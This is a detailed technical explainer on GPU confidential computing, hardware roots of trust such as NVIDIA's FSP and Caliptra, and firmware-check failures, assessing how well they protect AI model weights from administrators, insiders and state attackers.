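# GPU confidential computing and hardware roots of trust: how mature they are for protecting AI model weights

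## What confidential computing protects and from whom

Confidential computing is a set of hardware features that keep data unreadable to the owner or operator of a machine while the machine processes it. Makers of central processors (CPUs) offered it first. NVIDIA, whose graphics processing units (GPUs) run much of the world's AI, added it with its Hopper generation of chips, of which the H100 is the best known, and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. An AI developer can use confidential computing to hide its users' data and its own model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs treat these as separate problems in a 2025 paper on running models confidentially.

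Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model while avoiding nearly all of its cost. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief also needs the model's architecture, but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

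### The path of the weights through a server

Encryption protects model weights well in storage and in transit, but not during use, because an ordinary accelerator (a chip built for AI computation, such as a GPU) can only compute on unencrypted weights. OpenAI addressed this gap in its 2024 proposals for securing AI infrastructure. According to the news site The Decoder, it wanted weights to stay encrypted until they reach the GPU.

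If a model's weights are encrypted on disk, someone who steals the drive can't read them without the key. They first become readable when the serving software, which answers users' requests, fetches the key and decrypts them into CPU memory. On an ordinary cloud server, the host operating system can read that memory, and so can the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. The infrastructure provider can then read anything in host memory, according to *Security Model*, customer documentation from the Canadian AI developer Cohere.

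From there the weights cross PCIe, the standard link between a CPU and its add-on devices. Engineers routinely attach analysers to this link when debugging new hardware. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes how such a device quietly records everything that crosses the link. The weights then enter HBM, the high-bandwidth memory in the accelerator's package, and stay there while the model is in service. A terabyte of weights does not fit in one GPU, so the serving software spreads them over several, which exchange data over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. While the model is answering requests, this traffic is mostly intermediate results, but in some training set-ups it includes the weights.

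Confidential mode changes most of these stages, though not all in the same way:

| Where the copy is | Ordinary server | Server in confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Disk and network | Ciphertext, if the developer encrypts it | Ciphertext |
| CPU memory | Plaintext, open to the host system and its administrators | Readable only inside the protected virtual machine |
| PCIe | Plaintext, open to a bus analyser | Ciphertext |
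| HBM | Plaintext, within reach of privileged software on the host | Plaintext, but the GPU blocks access from the host |
| NVLink | Plaintext | Plaintext between Hopper GPUs, ciphertext between Blackwell GPUs |

HBM is the exception because its contents are not encrypted. Edgeless Systems, a vendor of confidential-computing software, says the H100 decrypts its inputs on arrival and runs everything in plaintext from then on. Only access control protects the weights at that point, so anyone who managed to probe the memory directly could read them. For that reason, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) ask for tamper protection around both the compute cores and the accelerator's memory in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from a non-profit task force that includes security staff from the leading laboratories.

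### Basic terms

The usual definition of confidential computing comes from *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chip makers, cloud providers and software firms. It requires that the computation run in an environment isolated by hardware and that outsiders be able to obtain evidence of that isolation. Encryption is the common means of isolation, but the definition does not require it, so a GPU with plaintext in its HBM still qualifies.

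The isolated environment is called a trusted execution environment, or TEE. Outsiders cannot read the data in use there, or change that data or the running code. They include the host operating system, system administrators, the cloud provider and even the owner of the hardware. Only some TEEs also keep the code secret.

A confidential virtual machine is a TEE that covers a whole virtual machine. Early TEEs such as Intel's SGX had little memory and needed purpose-built software, according to *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. A confidential virtual machine runs ordinary programs, and the CPU shields its memory from the operator. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is TDX. Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs depends on one or the other, since the protected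 area starts on the CPU and extends to the GPU.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Firmware is the low-level software that runs on a chip or board beneath the operating system. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces* lists the parts of a confidential AI server, including the CPU, the GPU, the platform firmware, the host operating system and the guest image (the software that the model's owner supplies for the virtual machine). Confidential computing is designed to keep the host operating system outside the trusted computing base. The two processors, their firmware and everything in the guest image fall inside it. Outsiders can inspect little of NVIDIA's share. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), an independent study of the system, found only one open-source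 component, the GPU's kernel module.

The hardware root of trust is the part of a chip that everyone accepts without further check. It holds the chip's identity key and starts verifying whatever loads afterwards. On NVIDIA's GPUs, it sits on the die and uses a key that the manufacturer fuses into the silicon.

Remote attestation lets a remote party use trusted hardware to check a machine's firmware and software. The remote party sends a fresh challenge, and the hardware collects measurements of the firmware and software and signs them together with the challenge. The remote party then verifies the signature, compares the measurements with a list of acceptable values, and confirms that the reply contains the challenge, which rules out a replay of an old reply.

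Attestation protects weights only when access to something valuable, in practice the decryption key, depends on the result. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes a design in which the model's owner ships the weights encrypted, and a key-release service gives the key to the confidential virtual machine only after attestation passes. The host runs the model without being able to read it.

### Neighbouring techniques

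Disk encryption protects a file from someone who has the disk but not the key. A running server has both, so an intruder who controls its operating system can read the key or the decrypted weights from memory. Confidential computing still relies on encrypted storage, but it restricts where the key can be released.

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute directly on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the key holder can decrypt. The server never holds plaintext, so the data's owner need not trust the chip's maker to keep the data secret. The Confidential Computing Consortium rates the computation speed of homomorphic encryption as "low", compared with between medium and high for a hardware TEE. This slowness alone rules it out for models with hundreds of billions of weights. A typical scheme also gives no assurance that the server carried out the right calculation.

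Secure boot is easy to confuse with confidential computing because NVIDIA's design uses both. With secure boot, a machine checks the signature on each piece of software before starting it and halts if a check fails. The check happens inside the machine, so a remote customer cannot tell from it whether the software is properly signed. Secure boot also does not protect data from the operator, because an administrator who logs in to a properly signed operating system can still read its memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur make the first point too, writing that after a secure boot the host has simply trusted its hardware vendors, and that attestation is the extra step that tests this trust.

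### Four attackers

The Consortium wants to keep the platform's "owner/operator/pwner" out of a TEE ("pwner" is hacker slang for someone who has taken over a machine). It aims to make attacks by anyone in that position not "economically or logically viable", but acknowledges that nation states and some academic institutions may judge viability differently.

Confidential computing exists to protect against a malicious cloud administrator. Administrators legitimately control the host, hypervisor, storage and network, so on an ordinary server they could copy any customer's weights. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists all such privileged access among the threats its design defeats, along with support staff and anyone who pulls files off a disk. The design does not guarantee service, so an administrator can still switch the machine off, but a developer worried about theft can tolerate that.

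A remote intruder who has taken over the host faces the same barriers as the host's administrator. The protection is weaker if the intruder attacks through the serving software, which must accept outside requests. A flaw in that software may let an attacker run commands inside the confidential virtual machine, which also holds the weights. NVIDIA lists vulnerable inference code among the things its design does not cover.

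Confidential computing does little by itself against a laboratory insider who is allowed to change the serving code. If an engineer adds a few lines that write the weights to an outgoing connection, the hardware will measure the altered program and sign an accurate report of it. Whether the key is then released depends on who keeps the list of acceptable measurements, and if the engineer can add the new program to that list, every check passes. NVIDIA lists both a malicious guest image and a compromised key-release administrator among its exclusions. Some attacks need no new code. Thiergart and colleagues warn of attacks that combine individually authorised operations to smuggle data out, and find that current products have no mechanism against them.

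The measures that stop this insider are mostly older and more ordinary than confidential computing. RAND recommends that at least two people approve each update to sensitive code, and suggests tightly limiting the output rate of any server on which researchers run their own code. At its example rate of 400 kilobytes an hour, an insider would extract about 3.5 gigabytes in a year, roughly a third of one per cent of a one-terabyte model. Confidential computing makes such rules harder to get around, because unapproved code never receives the key.

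A state with physical access to the machines is the hardest adversary to defend against, and industry documents differ somewhat on which physical attacks confidential computing covers. The Confidential Computing Consortium counts basic physical attacks as in scope, including monitoring a bus, chilling memory chips to extract their data, and plugging a hostile device into a port. It excludes tampering during manufacture and long, invasive work on the chip itself, such as scraping away its layers or probing it with an electron microscope. Nertney and Mandakolathur draw the same line for NVIDIA's GPUs and claim protection against interposers, which are devices placed on a connection to eavesdrop on it. But NVIDIA's threat model for confidential AI services excludes physical attacks without distinguishing basic ones from invasive ones. A developer who expects a state adversary would be safer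 assuming that physical attacks are not covered.

So the designers had the first two attackers in mind. Protection against an insider depends on who approves code. Commercial products address only the cheaper attacks a state could mount.

### RAND's five security levels

Discussions of weight security usually grade attackers on the SL1 to SL5 scale in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which defines each level by the kind of operation that a system at that level can probably withstand. A RAND sequel about protecting research ideas, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the sizes of these operations and renames the levels for weights WSL1 to WSL5, though the shorter names remain in use.

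| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with some training, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with sensitive access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources |
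| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

The most capable states can mount more than a hundred operations a year of the size SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful at the SL5 level. RAND defines a system at SL1 to SL4 as one that "can likely thwart" its attacker. For SL5, it requires only a plausible claim that the system can likely thwart most SL5-level operations. In 2024, RAND judged SL5 out of reach.

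The security levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark list of measures. Encrypting weights in storage and in transit is a firm requirement from SL2, measures against insiders begin at SL3, and confidential computing appears at SL4 as one of dozens of measures. From SL3 upwards, the lists also include independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if all the others fail. SL3 requires two such layers, SL4 four and SL5 eight. A laboratory with flawless confidential computing and nothing else would therefore fall far short of SL4.

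Some of the four attackers could fall at more than one level of the scale. The laboratory insider belongs to SL3 by definition. A rogue cloud administrator acting alone is probably similar, but one recruited by a foreign intelligence service is part of an SL4 or SL5 operation. A remote intruder can be anyone from a hobbyist to a state.

The scale's upper levels are also less settled than its lower ones. The scale is based on interviews with 32 experts, who largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed fundamentally about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

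## How the H100 isolates a workload

Researchers worked out how to build a TEE on a GPU several years before anyone sold one. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) assumes an attacker who controls all the host's software, including the GPU driver, and can also tap the memory and PCIe buses. On an ordinary GPU, the driver manages the GPU's memory, so this attacker can easily map a victim's pages into their own program.

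Graviton required each GPU to have a secret key, fused in at manufacture, to prove its identity. It also changed the command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver. The driver would still choose where in memory to put things, but only the command processor could update the page tables, after checking a record of which program owned each page. The command processor would also wipe pages before another program could use them. The host could not read the protected part of the GPU's memory, and even the GPU's own compute engines could not access a smaller hidden part that held keys and the ownership record.

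Volos and colleagues did not change the GPU's cores or memory controller, and they did not encrypt its memory. Encryption with integrity checks would have reduced memory capacity and bandwidth, and an attacker would have to open the chip package to reach the links between cores and memory. NVIDIA later made the same choice. No GPU had the new features in 2018, so the team emulated them on existing NVIDIA cards and measured overheads of 17–33% on machine-learning benchmarks, mostly from encrypting traffic. *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) proposed another early design, which changed the connection between CPU and GPU instead.

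NVIDIA's approach grew out of a defense against film piracy. Its GPUs already had a protected memory region for decoded video, and any engine that read from the region would fault if it tried to write outside it. Engineers adapted this idea for Ampere, the generation before Hopper, and tested it with Microsoft in a private preview on the Azure cloud. The prototype could keep data secret but not code, and it could not stop an attacker from altering either. The H100 added the missing hardware, which the engineers requested late in the chip's development.

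### From reset to shared keys

The H100 has three settings: confidential mode off, confidential mode on, and a developer mode that re-enables the performance counters so that programmers can profile their code. The host chooses the setting, even though the design guards against it, either over PCIe or through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely.

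A new setting takes effect only after a reset. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) describes how the GPU locks its memory during the reset until firmware has wiped that memory, the registers and the on-chip memory. The firmware, which runs only if it carries NVIDIA's signature, then sets up a firewall before it opens the PCIe connection, according to NVIDIA.

The hypervisor next assigns the whole GPU to one confidential virtual machine. SEV-SNP and TDX still keep the GPU, like other devices, out of the virtual machine's private memory, so the two communicate through NVIDIA's driver. The driver runs inside the virtual machine, where the host cannot alter it. The main difference from Graviton is that NVIDIA's design trusts the driver, while Graviton treated it as hostile. NVIDIA's hardware therefore doesn't have to check every page-table update, but the trusted computing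 base includes a large and complicated driver.

When the driver loads, it opens a session with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for authenticating devices and agreeing on keys. The driver and GPU perform a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In its basic form, the driver picks a secret number *a* and sends *g^a*, and the GPU picks a secret number *b* and sends *g^b*. The exchange uses a mathematical group in which nobody can feasibly work back from *g^a* to *a*. The driver and GPU can then both compute *g^(ab)*, but the host, which relays their messages, cannot.

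Diffie–Hellman alone does not show who is at the other end, so a hostile host could run one exchange with the driver and another with the GPU. The GPU therefore authenticates itself with a certificate that traces back to the identity key in its fuses. The virtual machine also obtains an attestation report, and software in the virtual machine must accept the report before programs written for CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU computing platform, can run. A new session requires another reset, so an attacker who breaks the connection cannot negotiate new keys while the old weights are still in memory.

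The driver and the GPU derive all their working keys from the shared secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) counts 44 of them. The eight copy engines, which move bulk data, have 32. Each engine has four, one per direction for ordinary programs and one per direction for the driver. The GPU System Processor, which manages the chip, has six, and so does SEC2, a processor dedicated to security tasks.

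### Through the bounce buffer

After the key-release service releases the storage key, the virtual machine decrypts the weights in its private memory. The GPU cannot read that memory, so software in the virtual machine encrypts the weights again with a copy-engine key. It writes the ciphertext to a bounce buffer, which is memory that the virtual machine shares with devices and therefore also with the host. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext across PCIe, checks and decrypts it, and writes the plaintext into the protected part of HBM. Results return by the same route in reverse.

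*PipeLLM* (2024), a study of faster encrypted transfers, distinguishes this encryption from the CPU's encryption of the virtual machine's memory. The weights are therefore encrypted with a storage key, then a CPU memory key, then a session key on their way to the GPU.

The session keys are 256-bit keys for AES-GCM, a standard cipher. For each message, the cipher combines the key *K* with a 96-bit counter value, the *IV*, to produce a pseudorandom stream *S(K, IV)*. The ciphertext is *C = P ⊕ S(K, IV)*, where *P* is the plaintext and ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or. If two messages used the same key and *IV*, *C₁ ⊕ C₂* would equal *P₁ ⊕ P₂* because the identical streams cancel, and this could reveal a good deal about both messages.

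Both ends therefore advance the counter after every message. The receiver uses its own count, so a recorded message fails to decrypt if an attacker resends it. The cipher also attaches a tag that only a key holder can compute, so the receiver can detect any alteration. The AES-GCM standard limits the life of each key. In the early-access release, NVIDIA told users to restart the virtual machine at that limit, whereas Nertney describes software that replaces the key automatically.

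Commands also need protection, because a host that could forge them could interfere with the computation. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* traces how the driver handles commands for managing memory. The driver first sends SEC2 a set of signed instructions, which create 16 launch channels with their queues inside the GPU's protected memory. Later commands travel encrypted through the bounce buffer. A fixed instruction already in the channel decrypts the next batch into protected memory, and the batch then runs.

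### Access control in HBM

The H100 stores the weights unencrypted in its HBM, protected only by access control. NVIDIA considers memory inside the chip package secure against "everyday physical attack tools", and leaving it unencrypted lets the GPU compute at full speed.

In confidential mode, the GPU sets aside most of its memory (for example, 90%) as a compute protected region. A host normally reads a GPU's memory and control registers through windows in the PCIe address space. A firewall blocks the window onto the protected region and hides most of the registers, and a similar barrier stops other GPUs from accessing the region over NVLink. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, it cannot write outside it. Copy engines can, but their hardware encrypts any data they move out.

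The GPU also turns off its performance counters, which an observer might use to infer what a program is doing, and disables JTAG, a port that engineers use to debug chips. The management controller can still read the card's general health but cannot access customer data. When the customer finishes, the host resets the GPU, which destroys the session keys and wipes the memory again.

### Release dates and requirements

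The H100 went on sale in late 2022 without the software for confidential mode, which Edgeless Systems dates to July 2023. NVIDIA then released it in two stages:

| Stage | Date | NVIDIA software | Supported CPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early access | July 2023 | CUDA 12.2 Update 1, driver R535.86 | AMD Milan and Genoa; Intel Sapphire Rapids for selected customers |
| General access | February 2024 | CUDA 12.4, driver r550.54.15 | AMD Milan and Genoa; Intel Emerald Rapids |

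During early access, NVIDIA advised users to test only with synthetic data and non-proprietary models, so a developer who followed this advice would not have put valuable weights on a confidential H100 before 2024. NVIDIA (2024) describes the general release as a complete software stack for a single H100. NVIDIA announced the release publicly two months later, on 25 April, according to the blog index for its *Confidential Compute*. In the announcement, it listed faster performance and a hardened driver as the improvements.

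The general-access release supported one GPU per virtual machine. Hopper's multi-GPU mode came later and has weaker protection between GPUs. A later NVIDIA release let one server host several confidential virtual machines, each with its own GPU. Cloud customers can now rent the single-GPU version ready-made. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) used a Google Cloud machine with one H100 and a version 580 driver.

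NVIDIA intends to replace the bounce buffer with a direct encrypted link between the GPU and the virtual machine's private memory. Nertney and Mandakolathur say the link needs a Blackwell GPU and a compatible CPU, so the H100 will keep using the bounce buffer. Blackwell still used bounce buffers as of driver 590, according to the current version of *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*. Linux gained its first support for encrypting the PCIe link in February 2026.

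### What outside researchers found

Most of this account relies on NVIDIA's own descriptions. The main independent check is *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, which a team from IBM Research and Ohio State University published in 2025 and presented in revised form under a new title in 2026.

Only the kernel module was open to the researchers, so they inferred much of the rest from its behaviour. They modified NVIDIA's kernel drivers to record traffic with the GPU, and decoded it using 1,588 command codes from NVIDIA's development kit. They observed the closed CUDA driver by replacing OpenSSL, the encryption library it calls, with their own version. They also read the shared memory from the hypervisor, as a hostile host would, and compared their findings with NVIDIA's patents and talks.

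The team could not inspect the firmware running on the GPU. They also could not determine how SEC2 receives its firmware or which processor signs attestation reports. NVIDIA's patents describe SEC2 as the signer, but one of its presentations names a different processor. The team acknowledges that its account of how CUDA programs protect their code and launch settings is partly informed guesswork.

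To test the register firewall, researchers read the whole 16-megabyte register window, four bytes at a time, on two H100s. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the roughly 4.2 million fields returned zero, compared with about 12% in ordinary mode. But 1,042 fields still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not documented what most registers do. The researchers asked NVIDIA why these fields remain visible.

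Their most developed finding concerns the queue of messages the driver uses to control the GPU. The driver encrypts the content of each message but leaves the queue's headers and address table in plaintext. The table's first entry is its own address, so a host can find it by scanning memory for a 4,096-byte page that begins with that page's address. The host can then often infer the type of command from the headers. It can also move the queue's pointers, which the researchers think might let it reorder, repeat or drop commands.

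Timing also leaks information. Across 4,394 small transfers between the driver and the GPU System Processor, those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less, so an observer who timed them could tell them apart. The team recommended making the operations constant-time or adding random delays.

SEC2 can decrypt data but not encrypt it, so its completion signals reach the driver unprotected. Its queue pointers are also exposed. A host could redirect them to its own commands, but SEC2 would reject those because they lack a valid signature. The researchers first classed this as denial of service, which confidential computing does not try to prevent. In the revised version, they treated it more seriously, as an information leak and a partial loss of integrity.

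None of these experiments recovered weights or any other protected content. Gu and colleagues concluded that the system secures bulk data but not always the information around it. That is fairly reassuring for a developer worried about theft, since knowing when a GPU receives a command is far from knowing the weights. The closed firmware is a bigger reason for doubt, because these methods could have missed a serious flaw in it.

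The researchers reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security staff but published no reply from the company. NVIDIA changed one detail they had examined. Older drivers signed memory-wiping commands with a key reused from another task, while newer drivers use a dedicated key. The researchers do not say whether their report prompted the change.

### A host administrator tries to read the weights

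Suppose an administrator controls the hypervisor, the host operating system and the management controller, but does not open the hardware. The customer's virtual machine is running a model on one H100. Each of the obvious ways to reach the weights runs into a different part of the design:

| Attempt | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Read the virtual machine's memory | The CPU's isolation and memory encryption |
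| Copy the bounce buffer | AES-GCM encryption, with keys held only in the virtual machine and the GPU |
| Alter or replay traffic to the GPU | The authentication tag and message counter |
| Read HBM over PCIe or from another GPU | The firewalls around the protected region |
| Use the management controller or debug port | Restricted access for the controller, and a disabled port |
| Turn confidential mode off, or move the GPU to another virtual machine | A reset, which wipes the memory |
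| Install home-made GPU firmware | The signature check at start-up |
| Substitute a fake GPU | The certificate for the fused identity key |
| Prepare a GPU with confidential mode off, or with old and flawed firmware | The attestation check, if the customer makes key release depend on it |

The last attempt requires the most care from the customer. An H100 works normally with confidential mode off, and old firmware with a known flaw still has a valid NVIDIA signature, so the GPU will start in either case. The developer mode poses a similar problem. NVIDIA says this mode disables the security protections, while Nertney says that encryption stays on and only the performance counters are re-enabled. In all these cases, the customer has to notice the problem in the attestation report and withhold the key so that the administrator can't decrypt the file.

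An administrator stopped by all of these barriers can still look for a flaw in the firmware. The host can access some registers and alter the unprotected queue fields, and NVIDIA's closed-source firmware has to handle that input safely.

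## Hardware roots of trust and firmware

On an H100, firmware sets up most of the barriers that keep a host administrator from reading the model weights. It enables the firewall around the GPU's memory, wipes that memory after a reset and signs the attestation report. An attacker who could run their own firmware on the GPU would not need to break any encryption to read the weights, because they are stored in plaintext in the GPU's memory. The design's security therefore depends on how the chip checks firmware before running it.

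### From boot ROM to running firmware

A chip starts by running code from its boot ROM, a small memory whose contents the factory fixes in the silicon. Nobody, including the manufacturer, can alter that code afterwards. Later firmware comes from flash memory or the host, where an attacker might change it. The boot ROM therefore checks the first piece of changeable firmware, which checks the next, and so on, in a sequence called a chain of trust.

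On Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, the chain begins in the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small processor dedicated to security. It starts as soon as the GPU has power, independently of the host's CPU, according to the Linux kernel documentation's page *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*. The GPU then boots in four steps:

1. The FSP runs its boot ROM, which checks and starts the FSP's own firmware.
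2. NVIDIA's driver sends the FSP the memory address of the next piece of firmware, along with a SHA-384 hash of it, a 3,072-bit RSA public key and a signature.
3. The FSP checks the signature and, if it is valid, starts that firmware.
4. The new firmware checks and loads the main program of the GPU System Processor.

Until step 3, the firmware is in memory that the host can alter. Gu and colleagues found that the FSP copies the firmware before checking it, which should stop the host from swapping in other code after the check. The chip must also check the public key, since an attacker could send their own key with their own firmware. Chips normally check the key against a hash of the genuine one, stored in ROM or fuses, but the kernel documentation does not describe this step for NVIDIA's GPUs.

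Some NVIDIA boards also carry an external root of trust, a Microchip controller called the CEC1736. It checks the FSP's firmware from outside the GPU, and the FSP's boot ROM then repeats the check.

Secure boot accepts old, flawed firmware if its signature is valid. Some chips therefore also store a minimum version number in fuses, which can only change in one direction, and reject older firmware.

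Measured boot records which code ran but does not block any of it. Before each piece of code starts, the previous stage hashes it and adds the hash to a protected register. Software can extend the register but not overwrite it. In the usual scheme, the new value is *R′ = H(R ‖ H(code))*, where *R* is the old value, *H* is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. An attacker cannot feasibly find other code that gives the same final value. An H100's attestation report contains 64 measurement records. A customer can use them to tell a flawed old version of the code from its replacement.

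### Identity keys and DICE

These records are useful to a remote customer only if a genuine chip signed them. The GPU signs them with an attestation key, which it derives from its fused secret and measurements of its firmware. It certifies this key with a separate identity key in its fuses, which NVIDIA certifies during manufacture. The method resembles DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry body.

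The details of DICE are easiest to follow in an open design such as Caliptra, a root of trust that several chip companies develop together. The draft specification for version 2.1, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, describes a chain of secrets. Let *C₀* be a secret that the boot ROM derives from the fuses. The ROM hashes the first piece of firmware, *F₁*, and computes

*C₁ = f(C₀, H(F₁), security state)*

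where *f* is a keyed one-way function and the security state includes whether someone has unlocked the debug port. The ROM derives a key pair from *C₁*, signs a certificate for it and hands both *C₁* and the certificate to *F₁*. It keeps *C₀* to itself. Then *F₁* does the same for the main firmware, *F₂*, by computing *C₂ = f(C₁, H(F₂))*.

If an attacker alters *F₁*, *C₁* and every later key change. An attacker who exploits a bug in *F₂* while it runs can steal *C₂* but cannot derive *C₁* from it. A corrected *F₂* has a different hash and gets a new secret that the attacker cannot compute, so the owner can restore trust in the device with a firmware update. The ROM also writes the hash of *F₁* into the certificate, so a malicious *F₁* cannot hide its own hash.

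Anyone who learns the fused secret can compute all of these keys for any version of the firmware. Caliptra stores the secret in encrypted form, decrypts it in hardware at a cold start and then clears it. Factories are another weak point. They can let the chip generate its own secret or supply one from outside, in which case someone else has held a copy. CHIPS Alliance acknowledges that, with Caliptra 1.0 alone, an attacker on the production line could submit their own key for certification in place of the chip's. Version 2.0 protects the integrity of certification requests.

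A buyer can reduce reliance on the factory by burning fresh random numbers into two 16-byte slots after delivery. The chip then derives a new identity that an earlier thief cannot compute. This does not protect against later theft, for example while the chip is away for repair.

### Which firmware the customer has to trust

An AI server has many separately programmable parts besides the GPU. Most fall outside the trusted computing base:

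| Part | What its firmware does | Inside the trusted computing base? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Sets up confidential mode, manages keys and signs reports | Yes |
| CPU | Isolates the confidential virtual machine | Yes |
| Motherboard | Starts the host operating system | No |
| Board management controller | Lets technicians control the server remotely | No |
| Network card | Moves data in and out of the server | No, provided the virtual machine encrypts its traffic |
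| NVLink switch | Carries data between GPUs | Yes for confidentiality on Hopper, where the data is in plaintext |

A flaw in the CPU's firmware can undo the GPU's protection, because the confidential virtual machine holds the weights before they reach the GPU and controls the GPU's configuration. Gu and colleagues list twelve studies that found flaws in AMD's or Intel's confidential virtual machines. Mitigating these flaws requires firmware and microcode updates.

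### Caliptra, an open alternative

Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA established the Caliptra root of trust in 2022. It is intended for data-centre hardware, including CPUs, GPUs and storage drives. CHIPS Alliance, a Linux Foundation project for open chip designs, hosts the circuit design and firmware, which anyone may build into a chip. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025), a post on Microsoft's Azure blog, reports that the complete block needs about 1.64 million logic gates. About 62% of them are for cryptography and key handling.

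In Caliptra's first version, the host chip's boot code measured each piece of firmware, and Caliptra only stored the results and signed the collection. Before loading its own main firmware, Caliptra can hold at most eight of these measurements. If the chip produces more, it must disable attestation until the next cold restart. Version 2 added an optional mode in which Caliptra itself checks and authorises the firmware for the rest of the chip.

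A presentation, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), gives this roadmap:

| Version | Date | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | February 2024 | Identity, measurement, attestation |
| 1.1 | September 2024 | Fixes to 1.0 |
| 2.0 | April 2025 | Secure boot for the whole chip, quantum-resistant signatures |
| 2.1 | September 2025 | Quantum-resistant key exchange, key management for encrypted drives |

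These dates are for the design. Chip makers still have to integrate, test and manufacture it, so version 2.1 will reach servers well after September 2025.

It is unclear which AI accelerators on sale in late 2026 contain Caliptra. Bryankel reports "broad adoption" without naming a product. Hopper and Blackwell use NVIDIA's own FSP as their root of trust. An AMD brochure advertises DICE identity and attestation on its MI350 accelerators, and AMD (2026) lists secure boot as a feature of the newer MI400 series. Many roots of trust offer these functions, so neither description shows whether these accelerators contain Caliptra. Early in the project, SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported, after conversations with engineers, that Microsoft and Google would probably require such a root of trust in every processor, network chip and storage controller they buy.

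An open root of trust has two advantages over a proprietary one: outsiders can read its boot code before the chip is made, and several companies can share the cost of checking it. Caliptra also requires two signatures on its firmware, one from the chip's vendor and one from its owner. If the owner has burned a hash of their key into the chip's fuses, Caliptra rejects firmware that lacks their signature. Otherwise, it takes the owner's key from the firmware image and only reports which key it found. A cloud provider could burn in its key hash to stop a vendor, or a thief with the vendor's key, from changing Caliptra's firmware without the provider's signature.

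Caliptra covers only a small part of an accelerator. A GPU with a perfect copy of it could still run millions of lines of closed firmware, which Caliptra would measure without detecting bugs. Buyers also cannot easily confirm that the circuits in their chip match the published design.

OpenTitan, which Google launched in 2019 and the non-profit lowRISC maintains, is another open root of trust. Its first design is a separate security chip with its own processor, but the project has also developed a version for use inside larger chips. A separate chip can protect a motherboard or a management controller without changes to the main processor. CHIPS Alliance argues for building the root of trust into the processor because a reasonably skilled attacker with physical access can bypass a separate chip's checks by tampering with the wires between them. Caliptra's location inside the processor is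 therefore better for an accelerator that holds valuable weights, but only the accelerator's maker can build it in.

### When firmware checks fail

Supermicro, a large server maker, has had repeated flaws in the firmware check on its baseboard management controllers. In January 2025 it published patches for three flaws, one of which (CVE-2024-10237) let an attacker install malicious firmware despite the signature check. Researchers at Binarly, a firmware-security company, then bypassed the patch and found a similar flaw in other Supermicro products (Ivanov, 2025).

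The flaws arose because the controller located the signed regions by reading a table inside the uploaded image. An attacker could supply a false table that pointed to untouched copies of the original code, and the signature check would pass even though the signature no longer covered the code that would run. One of the new flaws, CVE-2025-6198, also bypassed the controller's hardware root of trust, which should have detected the altered firmware at start-up.

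Supermicro's next fix, for CVE-2025-6198, was also incomplete, and Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* attributes a further flaw to it. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, January 2026) also revisits the problem. An attacker who tricks an administrator into installing a crafted image would gain complete control of the management controller and access to the host's operating system, and the malicious firmware would survive a restart.

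Confidential computing is designed to work even if the host and the controller are hostile, so these flaws alone would not expose weights inside a properly attested confidential virtual machine. They would still give an attacker a lasting foothold from which to look for weaknesses in the GPU. The GCVE (2025) vulnerability record lists the technical impact of the first bypass as total, though the US cybersecurity agency CISA knew of no exploitation as of September 2025.

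Attackers can also steal a signing key instead of looking for a flaw. In February 2022 the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and criminals soon used the certificates to disguise malware.

That theft did not compromise the GPUs' own boot process, which does not rely on Windows certificates. There is no public evidence that Lapsus$ obtained the key that signs GPU firmware. A thief with that key could sign malicious firmware that would pass the signature check on every GPU that accepts the key. Measured boot would then be the main remaining defence, because the firmware's hash would not be on NVIDIA's signed lists of approved hashes. This defence would work only if NVIDIA kept the key for signing those lists somewhere the thief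 had not reached.

### Outside review of firmware

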